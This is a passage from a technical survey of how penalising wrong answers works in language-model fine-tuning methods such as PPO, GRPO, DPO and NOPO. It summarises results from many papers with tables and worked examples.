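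They also moved the KL penalty from the reward into the loss. Thinking Machines says later work found this loss term mathematically inconsistent, so it leaves the term out of its losses and offers a penalty in the reward instead.

### What sampling from the current model adds

When the answers come from the current policy, the expected reward $J$ has the gradient

$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, A(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

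PPO's average push against a mistake is the mistake's advantage times its current probability. For the same advantage, a mistake that the model makes 30% of the time gets 30 times the push of one that it makes 1% of the time, and the push shrinks as the mistake becomes rarer. RIFT's linear penalty is also multiplied by probability, which is almost zero for any one long stored answer. But a model that often makes a mistake will word it in many ways, and PPO penalises whichever wordings it samples.

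Sampling also makes it hard to penalise rare failures. If the model makes a mistake in 1% of its answers, 92% of groups of eight answers contain no example of it. If the model says something once in a million times, training will probably never sample it, even if a user has complained about it. A developer with a file of complaints could reasonably start by sampling many answers to the prompts that led to them, to see which mistakes the current model still makes.

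*DeepSeekMath* compared several methods on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Rejection sampling from the current model did about as well as rejection sampling from the original SFT model at first, and clearly better later, when the two models differed more. GRPO did better than both. It penalises wrong answers, which rejection sampling does not, but it also used graded scores from a reward model instead of a right-or-wrong check, so the penalties may not explain the whole gain.

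Samples lose this advantage as they age. In *BAPO*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models with GRPO on answers from increasingly old copies of the policy. Training was stable on fresh answers, but on older ones the model's entropy (how widely it spreads its probability over possible next tokens) fell quickly, and training sometimes collapsed.

### When penalties hold back the right answers

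Fresh samples don't fully prevent the displacement that DPO can cause. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers to each maths problem from each of three small models. For every problem with both right and wrong answers, they applied a single GRPO update to a fresh copy of the model and measured how the log probability of the right answers changed. On some problems it barely rose, and on others it fell. They call this lazy likelihood displacement.

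When the test was repeated with the negative advantages set to zero, the right answers usually gained much more. The worst-affected problems tended to be those where a wrong answer was nearly right. One problem was to count the odd primes below 30. The wrong answer listed the primes correctly and followed the right method, but dropped 29 at the last step and gave 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalised its correct steps as strongly as the mistake. Another penalised answer was correct but in the wrong format.

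Their theory extends the one Razin and colleagues developed for DPO. A token in a wrong answer does more harm when its hidden embedding is similar to those of tokens in the right answers. A score based on this similarity identified six of the ten most affected problems for one model and five of ten for another, where random choice would have found about two.

Removing the penalties did not raise the average score. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 19.1 on five maths tests before training, 41.1 after GRPO and 39.8 after GRPO without penalties. About half of the 1.3-point gap between the two GRPO runs comes from one problem on a 30-problem test, so it is weak evidence that penalties help, but there is no sign that they did harm overall.

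Deng and colleagues instead weakened the penalty only on tokens that they scored as close to the right answers. This raised the average from 41.1 to 41.9 in the same model, and from 33.9 to 36.3 in Qwen2.5-3B. The second gain depends on one test, AMC, where the model solved five more problems out of 40. More persuasively, the method increased the probability of the right answers on every problem they checked, and by more than removing the same number of penalties at random did.

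*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the theory to models that use search tools. It identifies a second cause besides similarity, which is the outsized effect of wrong answers that the model considers improbable.

### When penalties dominate the update

GRPO's advantages add up to zero within a group, but the updates may not balance. Suppose the two wrong answers in the earlier example have 2,000 tokens each and the six right ones have 500 each. If the loss sums over all the tokens, the wrong answers contribute four times as much as the right ones. The original GRPO avoids this by averaging over the tokens of each answer first, but many newer versions don't.

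Xi and colleagues found that tokens with positive advantages were a minority in their runs, both in number and in contribution to the loss. According to the paper, this is because models write longer answers to hard questions, which they more often get wrong, and make more mistakes early in training. When the researchers loosened the lower clipping limit, which lets through more penalties on unlikely tokens, performance dropped and entropy fell faster. Their method adjusts both limits at every step until positive tokens contribute a set share of the update.

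Liu and Chen (2026) tested the uncapped penalty in *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO*. They trained Qwen3-4B on maths problems, making four passes over each batch of answers, and sampled 64 answers to each test problem.

| Treatment of penalised tokens | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.3 | 61.1 |
| No upper limit (GRPO) | 34.5 | 59.4 |
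| Upper limit of 3 (dual-clip) | 34.5 | 61.7 |
| Upper limit of 1.2 | 37.7 | 67.2 |

Ordinary GRPO doubled accuracy but slightly reduced the range of problems the model could solve. The usual dual-clip setting hardly helped, while a much tighter limit improved both. Only about 0.2% of all tokens had a ratio above 1.2, but the highest ratio was about 40, and Liu and Chen attribute GRPO's loss of entropy to such extreme ratios. However, their dual-clip run already dropped every penalised token with a ratio above 3, and its entropy was just as low, so moderate ratios between 1.2 and 3 seem a more likely cause. They used one random seed and two small models, so the best limit may differ in other setups.

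Large penalties can also come from the advantage itself. *Towards Better Training Signal* (Huang, Liu and Chen, 2026) found that prompts the model already answered correctly at least 70% of the time gave a small fraction of tokens very large negative updates. This fits the GRPO table, where the only wrong answer in a group of eight gets an advantage of −2.65. The paper's method ignores any token whose ratio times advantage is too large in either direction. In eight comparisons, it improved the best accuracy by 1.6 to 4.0 points over PPO and by 0.6 to 1.5 points over GRPO. The limit must be chosen carefully, because a limit below 2.65 would discard the penalty on that one wrong answer before the first update, when the ratio is still 1.

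Penalties don't always narrow the range of a model's answers. Wang and colleagues, in the study that separated DPO's two pushes, found that negative updates in PPO and GRPO partly offset the positive ones without consistently steering the model towards its final answers. They suggest that this keeps the model exploring alternatives. Their finding can be reconciled with the falls in entropy, because the squeezing effect comes mainly from pushing down unlikely tokens. Newly sampled answers consist largely of likely tokens, and in the runs by Xi and colleagues, the tokens whose ratios had moved furthest from 1 were mostly unlikely.

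## How much penalties contribute, and which bad answers teach most

A GRPO update makes some answers more likely and others less likely, so its overall result doesn't show how much the penalties contributed. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects by training some models only on their wrong answers and others only on their right ones.

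The experiments used the 7,500 training problems in the MATH dataset. The model sampled eight answers to each problem, and a program checked them. Wrong-only training gave every wrong answer a reward of −1 and ignored the right ones. Right-only training gave every right answer a reward of +1 and ignored the wrong ones. Both kept PPO's clipping but had no critic and no KL penalty.

The researchers measured the results by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. To reduce noise, they sampled $n$ answers to each problem, counted the $c$ right ones, and calculated the chance that a random $k$ of the $n$ would include a right one:

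$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If two of eight answers are right, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test set and on AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME, pass@1 | AIME, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
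| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Wrong answers, plus right ones at a weight of 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, training only on wrong answers came within a point of GRPO at pass@1 and did not lower the model's pass@256 score. Training only on right answers also improved pass@1, but the model then solved fewer problems in 256 attempts than it had before training. The AIME differences at pass@256 are weaker evidence, since a single problem accounts for 3.3 points.

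Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B, which has a thinking mode for reasoning at length before it answers, with that mode switched off. Wrong-only training brought it to 94.0 at pass@1 and 98.0 at pass@64 on MATH, compared with 93.9 and 98.2 for GRPO. The original model already scored 94.5 and 97.8 with thinking switched on, so the penalties seem to have brought out an ability it already had, which right-only training failed to do.

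### Why a penalty can raise the right answer

A penalty doesn't specify a replacement, so the freed probability goes where the model's existing beliefs send it. Zhu and colleagues calculate how the logits change when the model samples a wrong token $y$ with probability $p_y$ and training penalises it:

$$\Delta z_y \propto -p_y(1 - p_y), \qquad \Delta z_j \propto p_y\, p_j$$

As with a plain negative weight, every other logit rises in proportion to its token's probability. Suppose the shop's chatbot continues "You have" with "30", the right answer, 60% of the time, "90" 30% of the time and "60" 10% of the time. One plain negative step of size 1 against "90" changes these probabilities to 80.8%, 11.0% and 8.2% respectively. The right answer gains because the model already favoured it. If the model had given "60" a 60% probability and "30" only 10%, the same step would have raised "60" to 80.8%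 and cut "30" to 8.2%.

A stored complaint only covers "90", so it can't correct that second mistake. If training instead sampled new answers from the model, most would now be "60", and the next round could correct the mistake by penalising them.

Zhu and colleagues give two reasons why these penalties do little damage. Tokens that the model is almost sure of, such as ordinary grammar, get a small push because $1 - p_y$ is small. The penalties on a problem also stop once the model no longer gets it wrong. When the model samples an unlikely token, their training code applies nearly the full push, as a plain weight of −1 would. The small push that their formula gives for such tokens is an average, which is low because the model rarely samples them.

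The formulas don't fully explain why wrong-only and right-only training had such different results. For any one problem, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{right}} = -P(\text{right}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{wrong}} = P(\text{wrong}) = 1 - P(\text{right})$$

If training could average over every possible answer, rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones would have the same gradient, because the two objectives differ only by a constant. The difference in results must come from training on eight samples at a time, and from details such as clipping. Right-only training raises the probability of the right answers the model happened to sample and lowers the probability of right answers it didn't. Over many rounds, the right answers it sampled early displace the others, which fits the fall at pass@256. Wrong-only training never favours one right answer over another in this way.

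### Where penalties alone fall short

Zhu and colleagues report that performance declined noticeably when they continued penalising only wrong answers for hundreds of steps, and that including the right answers at a weight of 0.1 avoided the decline. They worked mainly with Qwen models, which are unusually good at maths for their size.

*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on three models and found that training on both right and wrong answers worked best each time. Training on either kind alone still helped Qwen2.5-7B-Math, but it made a model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason worse. Qwen3-8B-Base guessed answers without working them out when trained only on right answers. When trained only on wrong ones, it began producing garbled text, because the penalties kept moving probability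 away from likely tokens and towards irrelevant ones.

The same study measured how many of the short word sequences in a model's answers had never appeared earlier in training. Training only on wrong answers produced the most new sequences, which Tang and colleagues interpret as the discovery of new reasoning. That may be partly true, but garbled text would also contain many new sequences.

How well the model already knows the task also matters. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 300 steps on maths problems or on SynLogic, a collection of synthetic logic puzzles. KOR-Bench, in the table, is a separate reasoning test.

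| Model and test | Before training | Wrong only | Right only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8 | 68.7 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 1.5 | 24.8 | 42.6 |
| Qwen, KOR-Bench logic | 8.0 | 6.8 | 31.2 | 46.4 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 35.7 | 38.6 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 21.0 |

On maths, where Qwen is strong, the three kinds of training gave nearly equal results. On the logic puzzles, training only on wrong answers produced no gain, while training only on right answers produced more than half of the full gain. Penalties still contributed a lot when combined with training on right answers, raising Qwen's SynLogic score from 24.8 to 42.6.

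Sampling noise is a likely reason. A model that solves 2% of puzzles produces 49 wrong answers for every right one. On average, penalising the 49 has the same effect as rewarding the one, but the penalties push the model in 49 different directions, and the small part they have in common is easily lost in the noise. On tasks where the model is usually right, the wrong answers give the cleaner signal.

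Wu and colleagues conclude that wrong-only training works when the model is already strong at a task, as measured by pass@k. But they class Llama as weak at maths, and wrong-only training still raised its MATH500 score by 4.4 points, slightly more than right-only training did. They also rule out the simpler explanation that Qwen had memorised the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 problem, Qwen could complete the rest word for word 21% of the time, against 4% for Llama. But other shortcuts that worked for Qwen on maths, such as rewarding the majority answer, also worked on a reasoning test that showed no sign of memorisation.

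*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes a similar limit: ordinary training with right-or-wrong rewards helps when the model's most common answer is right, and does harm when the right answer is present but less common than a wrong one.

Most developers will want to both reward right answers and penalise wrong ones, but the best ratio is uncertain. Zhu and colleagues gave right answers a tenth of the weight of wrong ones. Tang and colleagues tried several ratios on Qwen2.5-7B-Math and got the best validation results at one half. They also found that the ratio mattered much more than the absolute weights. Within wrong answers, stronger penalties on likely tokens raised the model's entropy, and stronger penalties on unlikely tokens lowered it, as the squeezing effect predicts.

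### What penalties do alongside rewards

Removing one kind of answer changes everything that happens afterwards, including which answers the model samples. Endpoint probing, the method Wang and colleagues used to separate DPO's two pushes, leaves the training run as it is. At each checkpoint, they compute

$$\delta = \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}} \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{part}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ is the ordinary SFT loss on the finished model's answers (the endpoint) and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{part}}$ is the part of the training loss under study. A positive score means that a small step on that part would make the final answers more likely. Suppose a model has two parameters and the endpoint gradient is (3, 1). If the upward push has gradient (2, 1) and the downward push has gradient (−1, −1), their scores are 7 and −4, and the full update scores 3. The scores add up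 because gradients do, which is what makes it possible to study each push separately. They also closely matched the actual effect of a single step.

When Wang and colleagues trained Llama models with NPO, which uses only penalties, the score stayed positive throughout. This is consistent with penalties steering a model towards particular alternatives, but since penalties were the only training signal, it would be strange if they had consistently opposed the result.

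The penalties had less consistent effects when training also included an upward push. In DPO, they pushed the model toward its final answers only late in training and only on unfamiliar prompts, whereas in PPO and GRPO they pushed it away from those answers. In PPO, the penalties slightly outweighed the upward push, and the full update was almost at right angles to the direction of the final answers. Penalties on fresh samples therefore seem to act mainly as a counterweight to the upward push.

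We can't tell from the score whether that counterweight is useful, because the final answers aren't necessarily the best ones. Wang and colleagues tested this indirectly by varying the strength of the penalties during PPO and GRPO. One version strengthened them as the number of problems the model solved on every attempt increased. The adjusted versions had higher average scores than the standard ones on chat, maths and tool use, over three runs each. The best schedule varied, so the results don't support a general rule that penalties should be stronger or weaker.

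### Near misses

If penalties help by ruling out answers a model might otherwise give, penalising a plausible wrong answer should help more than penalising an absurd one. Hamdan and Yuret tested this with a method called Likra, which uses two copies of a model. They trained both with ordinary SFT, one on right answers to school science questions and the other on wrong answers. To choose between options, Likra scores each one by its log probability under the right-answer model minus its log probability under the wrong-answer model.

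Suppose the question is "Which substance is a compound?" and the right-answer model gives "table salt" a log probability of −2.0 and "salt water" −1.8. On its own, this model would wrongly choose "salt water". If the wrong-answer model gives them −3.5 and −1.5, subtracting its log probabilities from the right-answer model's leaves 1.5 and −0.3, so Likra chooses "table salt".

With Mistral-7B, Likra scored 81%, against 66% for SFT on right answers alone. The improvement came suddenly, between 64 and 256 wrong answers. Going from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 points, although it took only eight more training steps. Replacing the right-answer model with the untrained model worked almost as well. A few dozen wrong answers can't contain much science, so Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the wrong answers helped the model use knowledge it already had.

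They then varied the wrong answers. Wrong options from the same question ("salt water") worked best, ahead of answers to other science questions ("reduce the energy requirements"). Even endings from an unrelated test ("is playing the piano") brought accuracy to about 70%.

However, no step in Likra lowers the probability of a wrong answer, so it does not train a model away from bad outputs. The combined model can't easily generate text, so all the tests were multiple-choice. Some of the gain may come from the model recognising how test writers phrase wrong options. This is a particular concern with HellaSwag, because a language model wrote that test's wrong endings. Likra raised Mistral's HellaSwag score from 83% to 96%.

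*Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) similarly reports that well-designed wrong options make multiple-choice questions more useful for reinforcement learning.

### Plausible wrong reasoning

Near misses are harder to collect for long answers, so *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* describes a way to generate them. The researchers used GRPO to train a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write convincing wrong answers. An answer received a high reward if it was well formatted but reached the wrong result, and a bonus if other models judged its reasoning good. Badly formatted answers received −1, so that the model couldn't succeed by writing nonsense.

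They then built DPO pairs with its answers as the rejected side and each target model's own correct answers as the chosen side. The target models had already been trained with reinforcement learning. The table gives average scores on seven tests, recalculated from the individual results because the paper divides the sum of the seven scores by eight.

| Rejected answers in DPO | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
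|---|---|---|---|
| None (no DPO) | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| Ordinary sampled mistakes | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| Plausible mistakes | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

Ordinary mistakes made all three models worse, and plausible ones made them slightly better. The gains of 0.3 to 0.6 points were smaller than the 2.03% in the paper's abstract, and they were uneven. The 7B model improved by almost five points on ARC, a science test, but got worse on three of the other six tests. The harm from ordinary mistakes is clearer, especially in the 3B model, which dropped by more than four points.

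Ordinary mistakes mostly involved faulty logic, while plausible ones more often involved applying a wrong fact or theorem within a coherent argument.

This seems to conflict with what Deng and colleagues found in GRPO, where penalising a nearly right answer held back the right ones. Both can be true, because a near miss contains the most useful information about where the model goes wrong but also has the most sound steps for a whole-answer penalty to damage. *ResRL* (2026) removes the part of each penalty that overlaps with the model's representation of right answers, aiming to keep the benefit without the damage. A developer with a short complaint and a corrected version can do the same by penalising only the wrong words.

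### Repeated mistakes

The other answers in a group can also show which mistakes to penalise most. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* that models improved more often on problems where their wrong answers varied than on problems where they repeated the same mistake. Their method therefore penalises common mistakes more and rare ones less. If a chatbot gives six wrong answers, five of them "90" and one "60", the penalty on each "90" grows by 6% and the penalty on "60" shrinks by 30%. When all the wrong answers are the same, every penalty grows by 20%.

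Making this small adjustment to the penalties in DAPO raised Qwen3-8B's average on seven maths tests from 47.8 to 54.1. The gain was only 1.9 points for Qwen3-4B with DAPO, and 1.6 points for Qwen3-8B with GRPO. Such a small change would not obviously produce a six-point gain, so another team needs to confirm that figure.

### Mistakes that a partial check can confirm

All these experiments assume that someone can tell right answers from wrong ones, but often a developer can only confirm some of the wrong ones. A program that crashes on a simple test is certainly wrong, but one that passes may still fail on other inputs. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, found that 64.5% of the Qwen3-4B answers that passed the public tests on TACO, a set of programming problems, were wrong. On logic puzzles, where the check covered only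 the format and the permitted values, 73% of the answers that passed were wrong.

GRPO would reward all of those answers, but the paper's method, negative-only policy optimisation (NOPO), rewards none of them. It gives each answer that fails the check the NPO penalty multiplied by the share of the group that passed. If 12 of 16 answers fail, each failure gets a quarter of the full penalty. If all 16 fail, none is penalised, because the model has produced no better answer for the probability to move to.

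Xu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on five sets of code, logic and maths problems using partial checks, then scored the models with complete checks. The table gives average pass@16.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.9 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 48.9 | 48.3 |
| Wrong answers, plus passing ones at a weight of 0.1 | 50.7 | 48.8 |
| NOPO | 52.9 | 52.1 |

The third row is Zhu and colleagues' method, which also beat GRPO in this test by another team. NPO without the group weighting averaged 49.4 on the 8B model, so the weighting accounts for most of NOPO's advantage over GRPO.

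These averages come from the problems the models trained on, so the results on new problems are more persuasive. After training on one set of programming problems, CodeContests, the 4B model averaged 29.5 on three other sets with NOPO and 23.3 with GRPO, compared with 23.7 before training. NOPO is still unstable, like other methods that train on wrong answers alone, and Xu and colleagues had to choose checkpoints from before the model's entropy began to rise uncontrollably.

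NOPO's advantage also depends on having many attempts. On CodeContests, GRPO raised pass@1 from 25.0 to 37.2, while NOPO reached 26.9. With 512 attempts, NOPO solved 67.0% of the problems, while GRPO solved 48.5%, slightly fewer than the untrained model. NOPO therefore suits a programmer who can run many candidates through a full set of tests, but GRPO would be better for a chatbot customer who reads one reply.

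The gain also depended on how many failures the check caught. Where it caught at least a third, NOPO beat GRPO by 3 to 7 points at pass@16. On maths problems, where the model checked its own work and caught only 9% to 13% of its mistakes, the two were about equal. User complaints are a similar partial check, since they are good evidence of a bad reply but their absence is only weak evidence of a good one. If only one customer in twenty reports a wrong return period, penalties based on complaints alone will probably achieve little until the developer can catch more of the mistakes.

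## How the options compare in results, cost and availability

DPO and PPO use different losses, and DPO trains on stored answers while PPO trains on answers the model has just written. If PPO does better in a comparison, either difference could be the reason.

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh et al., 2024) sorts the common methods by whether they sample new answers from the model during training and whether they lower the probability of bad answers.

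| | Only raises good answers | Also pushes bad answers down |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | SFT on chosen answers | DPO |
| Fresh answers | Rejection sampling | PPO, GRPO, online DPO |

Online DPO applies the DPO loss to pairs that the current model has just generated. Comparing it with ordinary DPO shows the effect of using fresh answers, and comparing it with PPO or GRPO shows roughly the effect of changing the loss.

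Tajwar and colleagues ran some of their tests with an artificial reward that depended only on the length of an answer. When the goal was answers much shorter than the model usually wrote, DPO did far better than SFT on the chosen answers, and PPO learned faster when its samples were fresher. Online DPO combined the two advantages and beat both ordinary DPO and PPO. When the goal was answers of average length, which the model already wrote often, all the methods did about equally well. A developer whose model usually gives good answers may therefore gain little from the more expensive methods. This doesn't contradict the finding that penalties alone fail on tasks where the model is rarely right, because DPO and PPO also make good answers more likely.

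### PPO against DPO in 2024

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained Llama 2 7B on the Anthropic dialogues and had GPT-4 compare the answers. GPT-4 rated PPO's answer better 42% of the time and DPO's 30% of the time, and the rest were ties. PPO's lead was narrower, at 36% to 28%, over an iterative version of DPO that repeatedly generates new answers with the latest model and labels them with a reward model. A separate reward model, not used in training, gave average scores of 0.611 to DPO, 0.678 to iterative DPO and 0.718 to PPO. By that measure, generating and labelling new answers closed more than half of the gap between DPO and PPO without changing the loss.

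They also trained the model on SafeRLHF, a dataset whose answers carry separate labels for safety and helpfulness.

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| The same, then DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after extra SFT on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Also dropping pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| Also dropping pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
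| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |

Better preparation of the model and the data raised DPO's safety rate from 55% to 96%. This supports the advice to drop pairs in which both answers have the fault or neither does. However, dropping pairs in which both answers were safe made the model much less helpful, probably because those pairs had taught it which of two acceptable answers was more useful. PPO was about as safe as iterative DPO and considerably more helpful, so fresh answers did not fully close the gap between DPO and PPO here.

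DPO did worst on code. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of the problems after SFT and 22.4% after PPO. After DPO on stored right and wrong programs, it solved none, and much of its output was meaningless. Iterative DPO reached 3.2%. Iterative DPO also did worse than SFT on APPS, another programming set, although its training answers there were not entirely fresh, because the base model wrote the samples and, when none passed the tests, Xu and colleagues used the dataset's own solution as the chosen answer.

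They also give a theoretical reason for DPO's weakness, using an example like the earlier one in which an unrated answer gained most of the probability. In their example, the reference model never gives that answer. The DPO loss still allows the policy to give it 90% of the time, but PPO's KL penalty would then be infinite. Real models never assign an answer exactly zero probability, so the penalty would be finite in practice, but it still applies to whatever the policy writes, including answers missing from the preference data.

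PPO needed careful tuning to achieve these results. On the introductory problems in APPS, the SFT model solved 38.6% within five attempts, while PPO with basic settings solved only 18.0%. A developer who tried only those settings could easily conclude that PPO does harm. With normalised advantages, larger batches and a reference model that slowly followed the policy, PPO reached 44.4%. On the 7-billion-parameter version, even tuned PPO scored slightly below SFT.

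*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a broader test, which started from the 13-billion-parameter model Tülu 2 and used the same labelled data for both methods. For PPO, that data trained the reward model. The table gives average scores over 11 benchmarks. The starting model scored 56.8.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
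| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO beat DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. Switching DPO from the worst dataset to the best raised its score by 6.3 points, so most developers will probably gain more from time spent on the preference pairs than from time spent on PPO. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* draws the same conclusion by comparing an 8% gain from better data with a 2.5% gain from PPO, but those figures are not comparable, because the 8% is an improvement over the model before preference training and the 2.5% is PPO's largest lead over DPO in mathematics.

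PPO's average lead of 2.3 points over DPO in safety came almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, where DPO cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 and PPO cut it to 79.4. PPO's 2.9-point lead in coding is more reliable, since it was ahead on every dataset. DPO was 2.5 points ahead on average in truthfulness.

PPO can also benefit from a better reward model, though the gain was small when Ivison and colleagues replaced their 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one. The average score rose from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because accuracy on school maths rose from 53% to 58%.

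### Fresh answers with the loss held fixed

A year later, *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separated the two causes most clearly. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the DPO loss and varied only how often they replaced the model that generated the answers with the latest version. They trained separate models for maths, where a program checked the answers, and for general chat, where a reward model scored them.

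| Training | MATH500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| DPO, generator never updated | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| DPO, generator updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| DPO, generator updated every step | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 |

Ordinary DPO achieved about half of online DPO's gain on each test, so the other half came from generating fresh answers during training. Among methods that used fresh answers, the choice of loss mattered much less. GRPO matched online DPO in maths and scored lower on AlpacaEval, but it scored higher on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, with GPT-4o as the judge (54.3 against 50.4).

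The answers did not have to come from the latest version of the model either. In maths, updating the generator every 100 steps gave a score of 58.9, as good as updating it at every step. Updating less often saves time because many machines can generate answers in parallel without waiting for the next version.

These figures probably overstate how well ordinary DPO would work for most developers, because its stored answers came from the model that training started with. Logs from another model, or from last year's version, differ more from what the current model writes. According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), earlier work found that this kind of mismatch hurts DPO more than PPO.

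Training on fresh answers may also help only if enough of them can be scored. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) compared online and offline DPO on a model that predicts protein structures, with a limited number of calls to a scorer. With 100 calls, the difference was negligible. With 1,000, online DPO scored 0.708 on a structural similarity scale from 0 to 1, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget. The test used a single protein, so the thresholds will not carry over to chat, but the result is a reason to expect little from online training when only a hundred new answers can be scored.

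### No fixed ranking

Later comparisons also found that stale data limits DPO, but PPO didn't come first in every setting. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared DPO with GRPO on HH-RLHF. As DPO moved the model further from the reference, the model kept getting better at telling chosen from rejected answers in held-out pairs, but the win rate of its own answers peaked and then fell. GRPO's win rate rose throughout the run, but DPO had the higher win rate at the same KL divergence when the models were still close to the reference. A short DPO run may therefore be a good choice if the developer decides when to stop by reading or scoring new answers, since accuracy on held-out pairs would not have revealed the decline.

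He et al. explain the pattern by where each method gets its labels. DPO learns from actual human preferences, but only for answers in its dataset. Reinforcement learning trains on answers the model currently writes, but scores them with a reward model, which becomes less reliable as the answers move away from its training data. Their method adds a term to the DPO objective for newly generated answers and scores them with DPO's implicit reward, so it needs no separate reward model.

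*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DPO and its variants did poorly on a summarisation task, and attributes this partly to a reference model that did not match the data. PPO did poorly on human dialogue, where the suspected cause was the Bradley-Terry assumption behind its reward model. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) also found that no method was best overall. DPO and KTO led in factual accuracy, PPO and DPO led in safety, and PPO best balanced short answers with proactive ones.

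Some recent texts still rely on the 2024 results. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), for example, cites the 42% to 30% result from Xu and colleagues as evidence that reinforcement learning has more potential. That comparison varied both the loss and whether the answers were fresh or stored, so it doesn't show that the DPO loss itself is worse.

### Avoiding one answer without losing the right kind of answer

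Few studies compare these methods on the narrower task of stopping a model from giving one particular answer. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compares them using questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Models often answer "Madrid" when they should name a different city.

Gemma 3 12B was trained on 14,951 pairs of ordinary and negated questions. SFT trained the model on an answer borrowed from another question of the same type. Unlikelihood training only penalised the original answer. DPO trained the model to prefer the borrowed answer to the original one. All the methods also had a term that kept the model's answers to ordinary questions unchanged. The table shows results on new questions from the same source. Its fourth column is the product of the second and third columns, which is the share of cases in which the model switched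 to a suitable kind of answer.

| Training | Changed its answer | Changed answers of the right kind | Changed to the right kind | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 99.7 | 58.0 | 90.9 |
| SFT | 96.8 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 8.0 |
| Unlikelihood | 99.9 | 54.0 | 53.9 | 75.2 |
| DPO | 100.0 | 42.8 | 42.8 | 73.6 |
| Their own method | 96.6 | 99.9 | 96.4 | 86.5 |

Unlikelihood and DPO almost eliminated the unwanted answer. But roughly half of the new answers were of the wrong kind, so both models gave a suitable alternative less often than before training. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed, so they would not have revealed the problem.

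SFT failed in a different way. Diversity is the share of answers in a category other than the most common one, so a score of 8 means the model gave the same alternative about 92% of the time. This works unless that alternative is the answer to avoid. In those cases, the model changed its answer only 18.8% of the time, down from 34.2% before training.

Unlikelihood's result is unsurprising, since its loss includes no replacement for the bad output. DPO's loss does include one, so likelihood displacement is a plausible cause of its result, although Yoon and colleagues did not test for it. They also ran DPO without the usual SFT stage, which may have made its result worse. They did not try SFT with an added penalty, which would have been a useful comparison for anyone who has both complaints and corrections to train on.

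Their own method takes the replacement from the model's existing preferences. A frozen copy of the model computes its logits for the question with and without "not", and the method extends the difference between them:

$$\tilde z = z_{\text{plain}} + \beta\,(z_{\text{negated}} - z_{\text{plain}}), \qquad \beta \ge 1$$

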